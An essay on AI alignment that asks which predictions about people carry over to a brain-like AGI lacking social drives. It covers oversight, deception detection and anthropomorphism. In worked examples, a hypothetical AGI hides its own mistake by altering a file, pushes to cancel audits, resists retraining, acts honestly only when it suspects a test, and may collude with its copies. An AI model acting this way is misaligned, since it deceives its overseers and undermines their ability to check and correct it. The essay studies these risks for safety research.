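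In 2025, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested part of this with 311 adults, who passed information from person to person along chains. Each chain was made up of autistic people, non-autistic people or a mix of both. The mixed chains did as well as the others, although they had lost more information in an earlier, smaller study by Crompton's group.

This is evidence against one prediction of the hypothesis, but two people can pass on a story accurately and yet fail to predict what the other will want or do. Milton's idea could still be right about friendship, trust or reading facial expressions.

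Autism is also a poor proxy for a missing drive, because it can affect perception, attention and language as well as social motivation, and it varies greatly from person to person. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarises a study that compared 20 autistic men, 19 psychopathic offenders and 19 other men as they saw and heard expressions of emotion. In brain areas involved in movement and touch, the offenders responded less than the other men to almost every emotion, while the autistic men responded less only to laughter and disgust. So two groups that supposedly both lack empathy can differ from other people in different ways.

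Milton argues that when people fail to understand an autistic person, they may blame that person's supposed lack of empathy and overlook their own. Overseers who can't make sense of an AGI's behaviour might similarly conclude that it is malfunctioning, when it is competently pursuing something they haven't thought of.

### From other people to an AGI

The pain-insensitive patients are the best evidence that people can predict the usual causes and signs of a feeling they have never had. The patients seem to do this less well when they judge an unfamiliar event without anyone's reaction to guide them. The findings on SM and Meffert's offenders suggest that people sometimes have the necessary ability but need a prompt to use it. A person's own active drives can cause a different kind of error, since thirsty people misjudge others despite knowing a great deal about thirst.

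All of these people grew up among other humans, learned a human language and had most of the usual human drives. This gave them several ways to understand feelings they lacked. Someone who has never felt pain can compare it to grief, watch people's faces, or ask a friend how much something hurts, and the friend will usually tell the truth. An AGI might not naturally show what it wants, and it could have a reason to lie when asked.

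An overseer could still learn from experience, as the patients did, if the machine's behaviour gave reliable feedback. But the patients had years to learn, and the people around them did not become more capable or change their drives, as a machine might from one version to the next.

In a closer test, ordinary people would predict the behaviour of someone who lacks a drive they have. None of the psychopathy studies described here did this. Researchers could give people with strong psychopathic traits and people with weak ones a series of real choices, such as whether to keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them and nobody would check. Other people with strong or weak traits would then predict those choices.

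If ordinary observers overestimated how many promises the psychopathic participants would keep, and psychopathic observers did not, that would be evidence that shared drives improve prediction. The researchers could then tell the ordinary observers about the participants' motives and see whether their predictions became as accurate as the psychopathic observers'. They could also compare the effect of a single explanation with that of weeks of practice and feedback. The results would still be about humans, but predicting whether someone will keep a promise is closer to an overseer's problem than recognising a frightened face.

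Even this experiment would not give a single percentage for how much of prediction depends on shared drives. The existing studies measured pain ratings, recognition of faces, brain activity and correlations with personality, which can't sensibly be averaged. A person's accuracy also depends on which cases a test includes.

Suppose an observer is right 95 per cent of the time when the other person's face is visible and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the face is visible in nine cases out of ten, the observer's overall accuracy will be:

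0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent

If it is visible in only one case out of ten, the same observer will be right 63.5 per cent of the time. An overseer might likewise predict an AGI very well during months of routine work, when machines with and without social instincts would act the same way. That record would be weak evidence of how accurate the overseer would be when the machine could gain something by breaking a promise.

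## Which predictions about a brain-like AGI carry over from people

Suppose a company uses a brain-like AGI to compare 400 protective coatings for solar cells. The AGI's reward function gives it some reward for discovering things and more whenever its supervisor marks a task complete. It has no social instincts. On Monday it recommends a coating, the supervisor marks the task complete, and the AGI moves on. On Thursday it traces a puzzling measurement to its own mistake. One laboratory had recorded its coatings' lifetimes in hours, and the AGI had read the figures as days. The coating it recommended is one of the worst, and nobody else has noticed.

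Anyone who has made a mistake at work can imagine what might happen next. Whether each of these predictions also holds for a brain-like AGI depends on whether it comes from the learning algorithms the AGI shares with people or from innate human drives it may not share.

| Source of the prediction | Examples | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared learning machinery | Learning by trial and reward, analogy, planning in imagination, generalising from early experience, perhaps wishful thinking | Yes, if the AGI really is brain-like |
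| Having any goal at all | Seeking information and resources, resisting interference | Yes, where these help with its goal |
| Shared drives | Guilt, pride, shame, boredom with solitude, revenge, kindness | No, unless designers add the drives |
| A mixture of these | Curiosity, honesty, patience, changing one's values on reflection | In part |

The table follows Byrnes's account of the brain, so researchers who disagree with him would move some of the entries.

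### What it notices and how it plans

The AGI discovers its mistake because a measurement differs from what its world model predicted. A person could discover it the same way, so this forecast depends on the learning algorithms the AGI shares with people. The reward for discovery also makes the AGI more likely to investigate the odd measurement than to ignore it.

A person might make the same mistake. A learner that generalises from early experience treats a new case like the familiar cases it resembles. If the first hundred sets of figures the AGI saw were in days, it would tend to read the next set as days too.

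Learners can make the same kind of mistake about other minds. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch him beat a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care, watches, and repeats that he doesn't care, and the boy thanks him joyfully. The boy has learned to connect winning with feeling pleased, and he assumes that other people make the same connection until his predictions visibly fail. An AGI might likewise start out assuming that its supervisor cares as much as it does about getting tasks marked complete.

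After finding the mistake, the AGI will imagine several things it could do and compare them, as a person would. This also comes from shared learning machinery. Byrnes gives an example in the comments on *6 reasons*. Someone who has enjoyed a single meal at a restaurant can plan a return trip a month later that accounts for the holiday bus timetable and a detour round construction work. The AGI could likewise make a plan it has never tried. It might consider telling the supervisor, saying nothing, or altering the file so that nobody will find the mistake.

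The AGI might also try to convince itself that there is no mistake. It expects extra work if its recommendation was wrong and no trouble if it was right, so its steering subsystem may favour the thought that it was right, and the AGI may spend longer on reasons to believe this. But its world model still learns from failed predictions, even when the lesson is unpleasant, and its reward for discovery also works against wishful thinking. This makes wishful thinking the least certain prediction in its group.

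### Whether it reports the mistake

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against assuming that a machine has a human drive because it needs the behaviour that drive produces in people. A machine can avoid destruction without fearing death, and it may likewise report its mistakes without feeling a duty to.

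Suppose the AGI would lose 3 points of reward by redoing the work. If it hides the mistake and someone finds out, it will lose 20 points because the supervisor will give it less work. Saying nothing takes no effort but leaves a 10 per cent chance of discovery. Altering the file takes effort worth 1 point and reduces the chance to 2 per cent. Frequent audits raise these chances to 25 and 15 per cent. The last column shows a human analyst who faces the ordinary checks but also loses 2 points to guilt for hiding the mistake.

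| Option | AGI, ordinary checks | AGI, frequent audits | Person who feels guilt, ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the mistake | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Say nothing | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Alter the file | −1.4 | −4 | −3.4 |

Under ordinary checks, the AGI does best by altering the file to hide its mistake. If audits are frequent, it reports the mistake instead, as the person does out of guilt. Someone who saw only the report could not tell whether audits or guilt had prompted it.

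People could predict that the AGI will choose whichever option reduces its reward least, and that it will resist interference. Both predictions follow from its having a goal, so they would also apply to a machine with very different drives. Audits reduce this AGI's reward, so it would have a reason to persuade the supervisor to cancel them if it could. How far it would go depends on how much it expects to gain and on whether it cares about future tasks at all, because instrumental convergence applies most strongly to desires about what happens in the future.

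The answer also depends on what the AGI came to want. If it learned to want coatings that last, rather than a supervisor's mark, it would report the mistake even without audits, because a bad recommendation would work against that goal. During training, lasting coatings and the supervisor's mark probably went together nearly every time, so its past behaviour may not show which it wants.

A human analyst might feel a pull towards reporting even if they were certain that nobody would find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. He thinks the pull may be very small, and he gives reasons why someone confident they won't be caught might still break the rule.

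### What it feels

Most people in the AGI's position would feel ashamed, and they might picture the supervisor's face when the supervisor hears the news. Byrnes traces this reaction to Approval Reward, the drive that makes other people's good opinion rewarding, so he would not expect it in the AGI. For the same reason, the AGI would not feel proud of owning up.

The AGI could have something like disappointment after making a mistake. If it now expected to lose reward, its learned reward model would lower its estimate of how things will turn out. The estimate would fall very little if the AGI expected to hide the mistake successfully. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the process would involve any conscious feeling.

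Boredom with solitude also depends on drives. Byrnes suspects that loneliness and the wish to think about other people come from brain circuits separate from the one behind Approval Reward. An AGI that lacked those circuits could work alone for months without missing company. It might still lose interest in a set of measurements that had stopped surprising it, because they would no longer give it a reward for discovery.

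An AGI without a drive for revenge or kindness could still act vengefully or kindly when that was useful, as readers of Soares's essay pointed out. One quoted a Harry Potter story in which Harry tells the sinister Professor Quirrell that being nice is sometimes the more effective strategy, and Quirrell resolves to practise acts of goodwill. So a prediction that the AGI will be considerate to its supervisor could hold for months, even if the person who made it was wrong about the reason.

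Some of these placements are disputed. Millidge would expect a little kindness to come from the learning algorithms, and Cannell thinks revenge needs only anger and planning. Researchers also disagree about where people's concern for norms comes from. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list explanations ranging from reinforcement learning to inherited adaptations specific to norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better than the leading theory, which holds that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules. If she is right, an AGI that learned among people might acquire more of this psychology than Byrnes expects, though it would still need some reason to care about the rules it learned.

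### Predictions with more than one source

Soares separates three things that "curiosity" can mean: the behaviour of investigating surprises, the human drive that produces it, and valuing curiosity as an end in itself. Almost any capable machine will need the behaviour. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the standard term "value of information" for the useful part of curiosity. A machine can estimate how much a piece of information would help it and look for it if that is worth the effort, without taking any delight in finding it.

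One reader of Soares's essay objected, much as Byrnes does, that a machine needs a reward for exploring until it is intelligent enough to plan this way. Another reader thought that even a young machine might manage without one. Each robot in a fleet could commit to a different theory of the world, and all of them could learn from the ones that succeeded, without any single robot being curious. The coating AGI does get a reward for discovery, so people can expect it to investigate surprises, but they can't assume it will be interested in the same things as a person.

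Honesty has at least two sources. Any planner has a reason to tell the truth when lies are likely to fail, as they are for an AGI under frequent audits. The other source is a dislike of lying even when the lie would succeed, which in people seems to depend on social drives. Without those drives, "it's bad to lie" tends to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying", as Byrnes puts it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

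Predictions about patience and changing one's values also carry over only in part. A machine that plans can wait for a later benefit, and any learner's desires can change with experience. But Byrnes thinks people rely on Approval Reward both to stick to long plans and to welcome changes in their own values. Intuitions about these two traits are among six common ones that he traces to this drive.

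### Six intuitions about minds

In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that these intuitions reliably predict people but not an AGI without Approval Reward. Readers challenged his explanations, and some of their objections, if correct, would change how far the intuitions carry over.

**People's openness to changing their values may not carry over.** Most people expect their values to change over the years and think this is often good. Byrnes explains this by arguing that people judge their own desires largely by whether those they admire would approve, and admired people often praise open-mindedness. An AGI without the drive for such approval would judge a desire by its results. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would have a reason to protect that desire, because a cure is more likely if it keeps wanting one. Suppose a company offers to retrain its human and AGI analysts to care more about accuracy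 and less about finishing tasks. A human might welcome the chance to improve. An AGI that wants to finish tasks would expect to finish fewer afterwards, so it would have a reason to avoid the training.

A reader replied that people have appetites that fade once satisfied and give priority to rare opportunities, rather than trying to maximise anything. This could explain why people don't guard their goals closely, whether or not they have Approval Reward. Byrnes disagreed with some details but accepted that approval isn't the only reason people differ from the machines he fears. Designers might be able to give an AGI a similar appetite by making its desire for completed tasks fade after ten a day, but it could still want to make sure it completes ten tomorrow.

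**Desires differ from urges.** People often feel that some of their wants are truly their own and that others are urges that get in the way. Byrnes thinks this is because thinking about oneself usually involves imagining how one looks to other people. Someone whose friends admire long walks may blame a skipped walk on an addiction to a silly book. If the friends admired reading instead, the same person might blame restlessness for an unread book. The AGI could be torn between investigating the odd measurement and finishing its next task, but it wouldn't see either desire as more truly its own. Byrnes tentatively expects such a machine to divide its time between its desires, and he doesn't think reflection would change them much.

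One reader's experience raises doubts about how stable this division is, even in people. The reader deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is a single anonymous report, though it fits Byrnes's mechanism well. If it is accurate, someone's "true" desires can change a great deal when they change whose approval they imagine, so knowing that a mind has Approval Reward would not be enough to predict what it will want after reflection.

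Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has said that normal people would change how they were helping some creatures if the creatures really disliked it. Byrnes agrees, and thinks Approval Reward is the reason. On his account, the coating AGI would consider its supervisor's wishes only where they affected its reward, so it wouldn't report the mistake just because the supervisor would want to know.

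The best objection in the comments is that doing what others approve of may be rational. The commenter tips at restaurants they will never visit again because, they argued, nobody can foresee everything, and the waiter might save their life later that day. A sufficiently intelligent machine might adopt the same policy without any special drive. Byrnes replied, much as he had to Barnett, that people drop useful rules when the rules stop being useful. For example, he sometimes leaves his snow boots at home now that he knows why it is wise to wear them.

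This answer is good when the AGI can recognise the exceptions. An AGI that knows how often the company audits its files can work out when it is safe to hide a mistake. If it doesn't know, the reader's argument is stronger, and it may be reasonable to expect the AGI to cooperate cautiously until it learns more.

**Unorthodox scheming is rare.** Most people would never think of altering the file. Byrnes attributes this to people's need for approval at the first step of a plan, and he sees the same pattern in films, where villains make the clever, unconventional plans. In *Avengers: Infinity War*, the heroes refuse to let their friend Vision sacrifice himself, even though he begs them to and it could save trillions of lives, and the film presents this as the right choice. An unorthodox first step wouldn't deter an AGI without Approval Reward.

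A reader thought Byrnes was stretching the idea of approval too far, because if it can explain why someone saves up for a car, it can explain almost anything. The reader couldn't see what it predicts that other theories don't. Another reader suggested that saving feels good because the saver is making progress. Byrnes agreed that other drives can support long plans. For example, a hungry person may spend an hour going out to buy food even if embarrassed to do so.

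This disagreement affects whether we should expect a brain-like AGI to be patient. If progress towards a goal feels good in itself, patience may come from the learning algorithms, and an AGI would probably have it. If people need pride to keep going, patience depends on the shared drives instead. Psychologists could test this by comparing how long people stick to plans their friends admire with how long they stick to equally useful plans they have to keep secret.

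**Norms sustain themselves.** Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of people are motivated to follow norms for their own sake and to enforce them. This leaves enough honest judges, police officers and tax officials to deal with the rest. Without such people, anyone who bought a burglar alarm would have to worry that the installer was a thief and that everyone who recommended the installer was in on it. He expects none of the first brain-like AGIs to have this motivation by default. A human colleague checking the coating AGI's work might report the altered file because altering it was wrong. A second copy of the AGI doing the same check would report the file if finding mistakes earned reward, but might keep quiet if the first copy could do it a favour in return.

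A reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that Approval Reward could explain how enforcement begins, because people can win approval by punishing a liar only if others already see punishing liars as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied with a story about two sisters who have to share a meal, in which Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry with those who oppose what they value. Someone can then impress a friend by getting angry with a person who breaks a rule the friend values.

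Byrnes hasn't worked out how Alice's brain comes to treat Beth as an enemy, so his answer is incomplete. It also depends on hostile drives, which he would prefer to leave out of an AGI. An AGI with only the friendly drives might therefore follow norms without wanting to punish anyone who breaks them.

Another reader suggested that AIs might cooperate out of self-interest, because none of them would want a single AI to dominate the rest. This prediction depends on the AIs having goals, whatever those goals are. It gives some reason to expect stable rules among AIs of similar power, but those rules would not necessarily protect people.

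**People are not mere resources.** Byrnes illustrates this intuition in *Foom & Doom 2* with a man named Ahmed queuing for ice cream. A person with no social drives who sees him learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, and will join the queue only if they want ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed himself. They might feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or decide that only losers buy ice cream there. Byrnes thinks these reactions come so easily that people mistake them for part of understanding what they see. To the coating AGI, the supervisor would be a complicated part of the world that marks tasks complete.

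One reader objected strongly to treating this as the normal state of an intelligent mind. Humans, the only known example of human-level general intelligence, are deeply social, and their ability to understand other people is tied to empathy. The reader didn't think Byrnes had shown that the two can be separated. Byrnes answered that people understand others without empathizing with them all the time. For example, they lock prison doors because they know prisoners want to escape, and torturers rely on their victims having feelings.

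Jailers and torturers show that people can use their understanding of others without caring about them. But most jailers and torturers presumably cared about someone, so they are weaker evidence about a mind that has never cared about anyone. It is safer to predict that the AGI will learn to understand its supervisor, since this helps it get tasks marked complete. Whether it will also see the supervisor as more than a means to that end depends on its drives.

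### What it does next time

It is safe to predict that a brain-like AGI will pursue what earned it reward, because that is how such a machine learns, but the prediction is incomplete until someone specifies what earned the reward. The prediction "It will regret this" combines two claims. The first, that the AGI will think less of an action that turned out badly for it, is true of any learner of this kind. The second, that it will be sorry to have let someone down, is true only if it has a social drive.

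The difference matters most when nobody discovers the mistake. A human analyst might still remember the shame and check every unit for years. The AGI submitted its work without checking the units and received its full reward, so learning by trial and reward would make it more likely to skip the check again. If it then altered the file and nobody noticed, it would also become more likely to alter files.

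The AGI would still learn something from the mistake. Its world model now includes that this laboratory records times in hours, so it is unlikely to misread the laboratory's figures again. It might also work out that a quick check on Monday takes less time than dealing with a problem on Thursday, and start checking when it expects this to save time. These predictions follow from the AGI having a goal and learning the way people do. The table shows how far four ordinary predictions about a person would hold for the AGI.

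| Prediction about a human analyst | What carries over | What this means for the AGI |
|---|---|---|
| They will pursue what earned them reward | All of it | It will look for discoveries and completed tasks |
| They will learn from the mistake | They will update on what followed | It will remember the laboratory's units, but may also learn that hiding mistakes works |
| They will regret it | They will think less of actions that cost them reward | Little will change if hiding the mistake cost it nothing |
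| They will want to make it up to the supervisor | Nothing | It will do the supervisor favours only if they pay |

### A test for new predictions

Anyone can check a new prediction about a brain-like AGI in four steps:

1. Restate the prediction as something the AGI would do, without any words for feelings or character.
2. Ask whether doing this would help with almost any goal. If so, expect it in situations where it pays, and don't count on it elsewhere.
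3. If not, imagine a clever person who has no body to look after, never feels lonely, and doesn't care what anyone else thinks or feels. If the prediction would be wrong about this person, drop it unless someone can point to the part of the reward function that would make it true.
4. If the prediction would still be right, ask which learning process would produce the behaviour. Then replace whatever a human would want with what this particular machine has learned to want.

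The third step should use an imaginary person rather than a real sociopath. Real sociopaths are often lazy and impulsive, which Byrnes attributes to chronically low bodily arousal, and there is no reason to expect this in an AGI. The third step also assumes that social motives need innate drives of their own. Someone who accepts Millidge's theory would keep some predictions of kindness that this step rules out, at least for an AGI early in its training.

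Someone might predict that the AGI will be grateful to an engineer who repairs its camera. Restated, the prediction is that it will do the engineer favours in return. Favours help with many goals if the AGI may need the engineer again, so it is reasonable to expect them until the engineer changes jobs. The imaginary person would stop doing favours then, so a prediction that they will continue fails the third step.

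Like a person, the AGI would get better at reading its supervisor's moods with practice, so this prediction carries over. It would use the skill to choose the best moment to ask for a task to be marked complete.

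## False familiarity when people oversee a humanlike-seeming AGI

*False familiarity* is trusting a prediction about an AGI because the AGI seems humanlike, when the prediction depends on a drive it does not have. The coating AGI's supervisor could reasonably feel that they understand it after months of correctly predicting which measurements it would investigate, which plans it would consider and how quickly it would learn a new laboratory's methods. When it makes a mistake, they feel just as sure that it will admit it. But the earlier predictions depended on learning algorithms that the AGI shares with people, while this one depends on guilt, which the AGI lacks.

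### How trust spreads from plans to motives

The mistake could develop as follows:

1. The supervisor imagines being in the AGI's place and predicts how it will learn and plan. The predictions come true.
2. The supervisor concludes that the AGI thinks as they do.
3. They predict its motives by the same method, and trust the answer as much as the earlier ones.
4. The AGI learns what its supervisor expects and does it whenever this pays.
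5. The supervisor takes this as confirmation and checks the AGI's work less often.

The conclusion in step 2 would be reasonable about a human colleague, because someone who learns and plans like other people nearly always has most of the usual drives too. It becomes unreliable once engineers can build a system with the learning algorithms but without the drives. The supervisor may not notice the problem, because they imagine finding the mistake and confessing it as a single scene and can't tell which parts of it came from their own drives.

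The AGI can give the signs people expect without planning to deceive them. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to come to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, as the owner might hope. Similarly, if supervisors are more lenient after an apology, an AGI could learn through trial and reward to apologise.

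Checking less often also changes the AGI's incentives. The coating AGI had a reason to report its mistake only when audits were frequent. If a supervisor saw it report mistakes for a year and cut the audits as a result, it would no longer have that reason.

### How much an apology reveals

Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that an AGI feels guilt and that it doesn't. An AGI with guilt apologises after a mistake with probability 0.9. One without guilt has learned that apologies help, and apologises with probability 0.85. Bayes' rule gives the overseer's new belief in guilt after one apology:

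0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The overseer has learned almost nothing from the apology, because both kinds of AGI usually apologise. The table compares the apology with other evidence, starting from even odds each time.

| Evidence | Probability with guilt | Probability without guilt | New belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apology | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Ten independent apologies | 0.349 | 0.197 | 0.64 |
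| One mistake without an apology | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| One honest act that the AGI believed nobody would see | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

It would take 37 independent apologies to provide as much evidence as the one honest act. The AGI's actual apologies would be even weaker evidence, because they wouldn't be independent. If the AGI has learned a general habit of apologising when its mistakes come to light, the later apologies come from the same habit as the first.

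These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.85, which nobody would know in practice. If an AGI without guilt apologised only 60 per cent of the time, ten independent apologies would raise the overseer's belief to 0.98. An overseer who wrongly assumes that a machine without guilt would rarely apologise could reason correctly from the evidence and still become far too confident.

The honest act is much better evidence, but it is hard to get from a capable agent. The overseer has to see the act while the AGI believes that nobody can. Suppose an AGI without guilt suspects a test half the time, and then acts honestly with probability 0.8. Its overall probability of acting honestly is:

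0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

The same honest act now raises belief in guilt only to 0.64, no more than ten apologies would. If the AGI suspects a test nine times in ten, belief rises only to 0.52. Overseers also reveal the test if they act on what they find, since the AGI can work out that someone was watching. They could test a fresh copy with no memory of earlier tests, which is impossible with a person, but a copy that knows how companies test machines might still suspect a test.

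### Why people see minds like their own

People attribute humanlike minds to much simpler things than an AGI. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to do this when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to deal with something effectively, or when they lack connection with other people. The first two conditions would often apply to an overseer, since a humanlike AGI would bring people to mind and the overseer's job would be to predict it.

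Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second condition. They asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that can run away from its owner. Some participants read that they could program what Clocky did when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would either run away or jump on top of them, and that they could not choose which. On a scale from 1 to 7 for having a mind, intentions and emotions, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

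In another experiment, 63 people watched videos of a household robot that stopped before it had finished acting. Some had to guess what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct guess. They rated its humanlike qualities at 2.20, while those who only watched rated them at 1.65. The robot behaved the same way for both groups, so needing to predict its behavior made people see it as more humanlike.

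The last experiment is the most relevant to overseers. Forty-two people watched short videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to describe two in human terms and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they better understood the two they had described in human terms, and that they could better predict what those two would do. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

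Waytz and colleagues measured how well people felt they could predict, but did not check whether their predictions were right. Their result therefore shows how thinking in human terms can raise an overseer's confidence, whether or not it improves their predictions. The effects were small and the ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so few participants can have thought an alarm clock had much of a mind. An AGI that could discuss its work would probably seem far more humanlike.

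An overseer who avoids imagining being the AGI could still misjudge it, because people also see machines as humanlike by drawing on general knowledge about humans, according to the review *Anthropomorphizing Technology*. For example, the overseer may assume that the AGI feels bad about its mistakes because human workers do.

### Judging whether it is telling the truth

The supervisor could ask the AGI whether it has hidden anything, but would have to judge whether the answer was true. Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). Without special aids or training, people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

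This means that 53 per cent of lies passed as true. If an overseer starts from even odds and the AGI's answer seems honest, the probability that it is honest becomes:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.53) ≈ 0.54

Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard the people they interact with as honest. An overseer who talked to the AGI every day might therefore trust it more than an outsider would.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines these results, focusing on people's bias towards belief and the experiments' use of equal numbers of lies and truths. The proportion of lies matters because people who tend to believe others judge more accurately when lies are rare. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right 59.6 per cent of the time, although they would still miss more than half the lies. An overseer could therefore seem to become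 a better judge simply because the AGI had less reason to lie.

An AGI's competence might also make it look honest. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared 66 kinds of behaviour across 153 samples with people's judgements about who was lying. People strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). An AGI that gave clear, well-organised answers would lack a sign of lying that many people look for.

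All this research is about people judging other people, and an overseer would have some advantages. The judges had to decide in real time, but an overseer could compare the AGI's answer with the laboratory's original files. This comparison would have revealed the error in the coating data, however honest the AGI seemed.

### From one ability to another

People also misjudge what a machine can do after seeing it succeed at something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people make these judgements about language models, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

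They explain why this matters with an example. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students normally learn first. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When users see the second model do multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. It gets a third of them wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

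Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict people's judgements and used it to compare eight language models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. If they required 99 per cent confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

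The gap at the high threshold is small, and all these models are now old, so current ones may not make the same errors. But one example still resembles false familiarity. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality. This made people more confident that it could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong: stabbing someone or taking away a son's games for skipping school. It got that question wrong.

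Vafa and colleagues also found that, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. So an AGI's good planning would mislead an overseer about its conscience only if the overseer thought the two were connected. It seems likely that overseers would think so, since people often assume a careful colleague is a responsible one, but the study tested only abilities. Researchers could test for this connection by showing people an agent's successful plans and asking whether the agent would report a mistake that nobody else had noticed.

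### Habits learned on language models

Many people will form their expectations of AGI by using language models, which can seem surprisingly human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes its model Claude expressing joy after solving a hard coding problem and distress when stuck. Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that people should often reason about such systems in human terms. They think a language model learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore argue that developers should predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would respond that way.

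Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. The models also began to express a desire to harm people, although the training had nothing to do with that. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Thinking about character explains why almost identical training can have such different results.

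A similar effect can improve behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI trained a model on an otherwise ordinary mixture that included a small amount of training rewarding beneficial traits, and reported that the model's behaviour improved well beyond those examples. One would expect this if training changes something like a character. But the model had learned from human text first, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would produce such a character.

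Language models also do things that no ordinary person would. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a consistent Assistant and failing. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes their theory harder to test, because they could explain almost any strange behaviour as a failed simulation.

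Another experiment raises the possibility that a model's preferences are not confined to the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem the model liked, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its later training, the model typically gave each outcome about an even chance across 50 versions of the test. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle whether all of a model's goals belong to the Assistant.

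They also expect that much more training after the first stage could give models goals that don't belong to any humanlike character. They did not notice reasoning about models in human terms becoming less useful in 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

Even if they are right about language models, reasoning in human terms may not work for an agent trained by reward. It works for language models because they learned their characters from human writing. Marks and colleagues themselves point out that networks that learned Go from a random start, without human examples, cannot have got their goal-directed behaviour this way. A brain-like AGI might read as much human writing as a language model does, but on Byrnes's account this would not directly make it behave like people.

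The same words could therefore mean different things from the two kinds of machine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded this, so the model was probably following a human pattern. Someone used to such displays may assume that a machine's distress serves no purpose. But a brain-like AGI without the relevant drives would tend to unlearn displays that interfered with its work and keep those that persuaded its supervisor to give it an easier task.

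A machine could also start out familiar and gradually become less so. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that to build up new sciences, the models would need some way to select new ideas by their results, and that this would slowly dilute what they had learned from people.

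A commenter replied that humans also developed science by pursuing results, and that their social instincts kept them from becoming ruthless. Language models might imitate both the pursuit of results and the social restraint. The disagreement is unresolved, but an overseer who had worked with successive versions of a system for years might not notice when their usual ways of predicting its behavior stopped working.

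### False strangeness

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake, *false strangeness*, which is rejecting a correct prediction because the AGI seems alien. Suppose the coating AGI's supervisor discovers the altered file and decides that nobody can understand such a machine. The supervisor may then fail to predict that the AGI will alter more files if altering this one earned it a reward, or that it will misread another laboratory's units if they differ from those it learned first. Both predictions follow from learning processes that the supervisor shares with the AGI.

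joaolkf's warning against putting oneself in an AI's shoes could encourage this mistake if people applied it to everything an AI does. The warning rests on a difference in motives, so it is a reason to distrust predictions about guilt or kindness, but not predictions about how a brain-like AGI learns.

Research on dehumanisation, in which people deny human qualities to other humans, suggests when false strangeness might occur. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) covers both dehumanisation and the tendency to see objects as human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reports that people with power over others have less need to understand them and are more likely to treat them as objects. An overseer who could switch an AGI off at any time might make little effort to predict it. But an AGI that kept surprising its overseer could have the opposite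 effect, as the unpredictable gadgets did.

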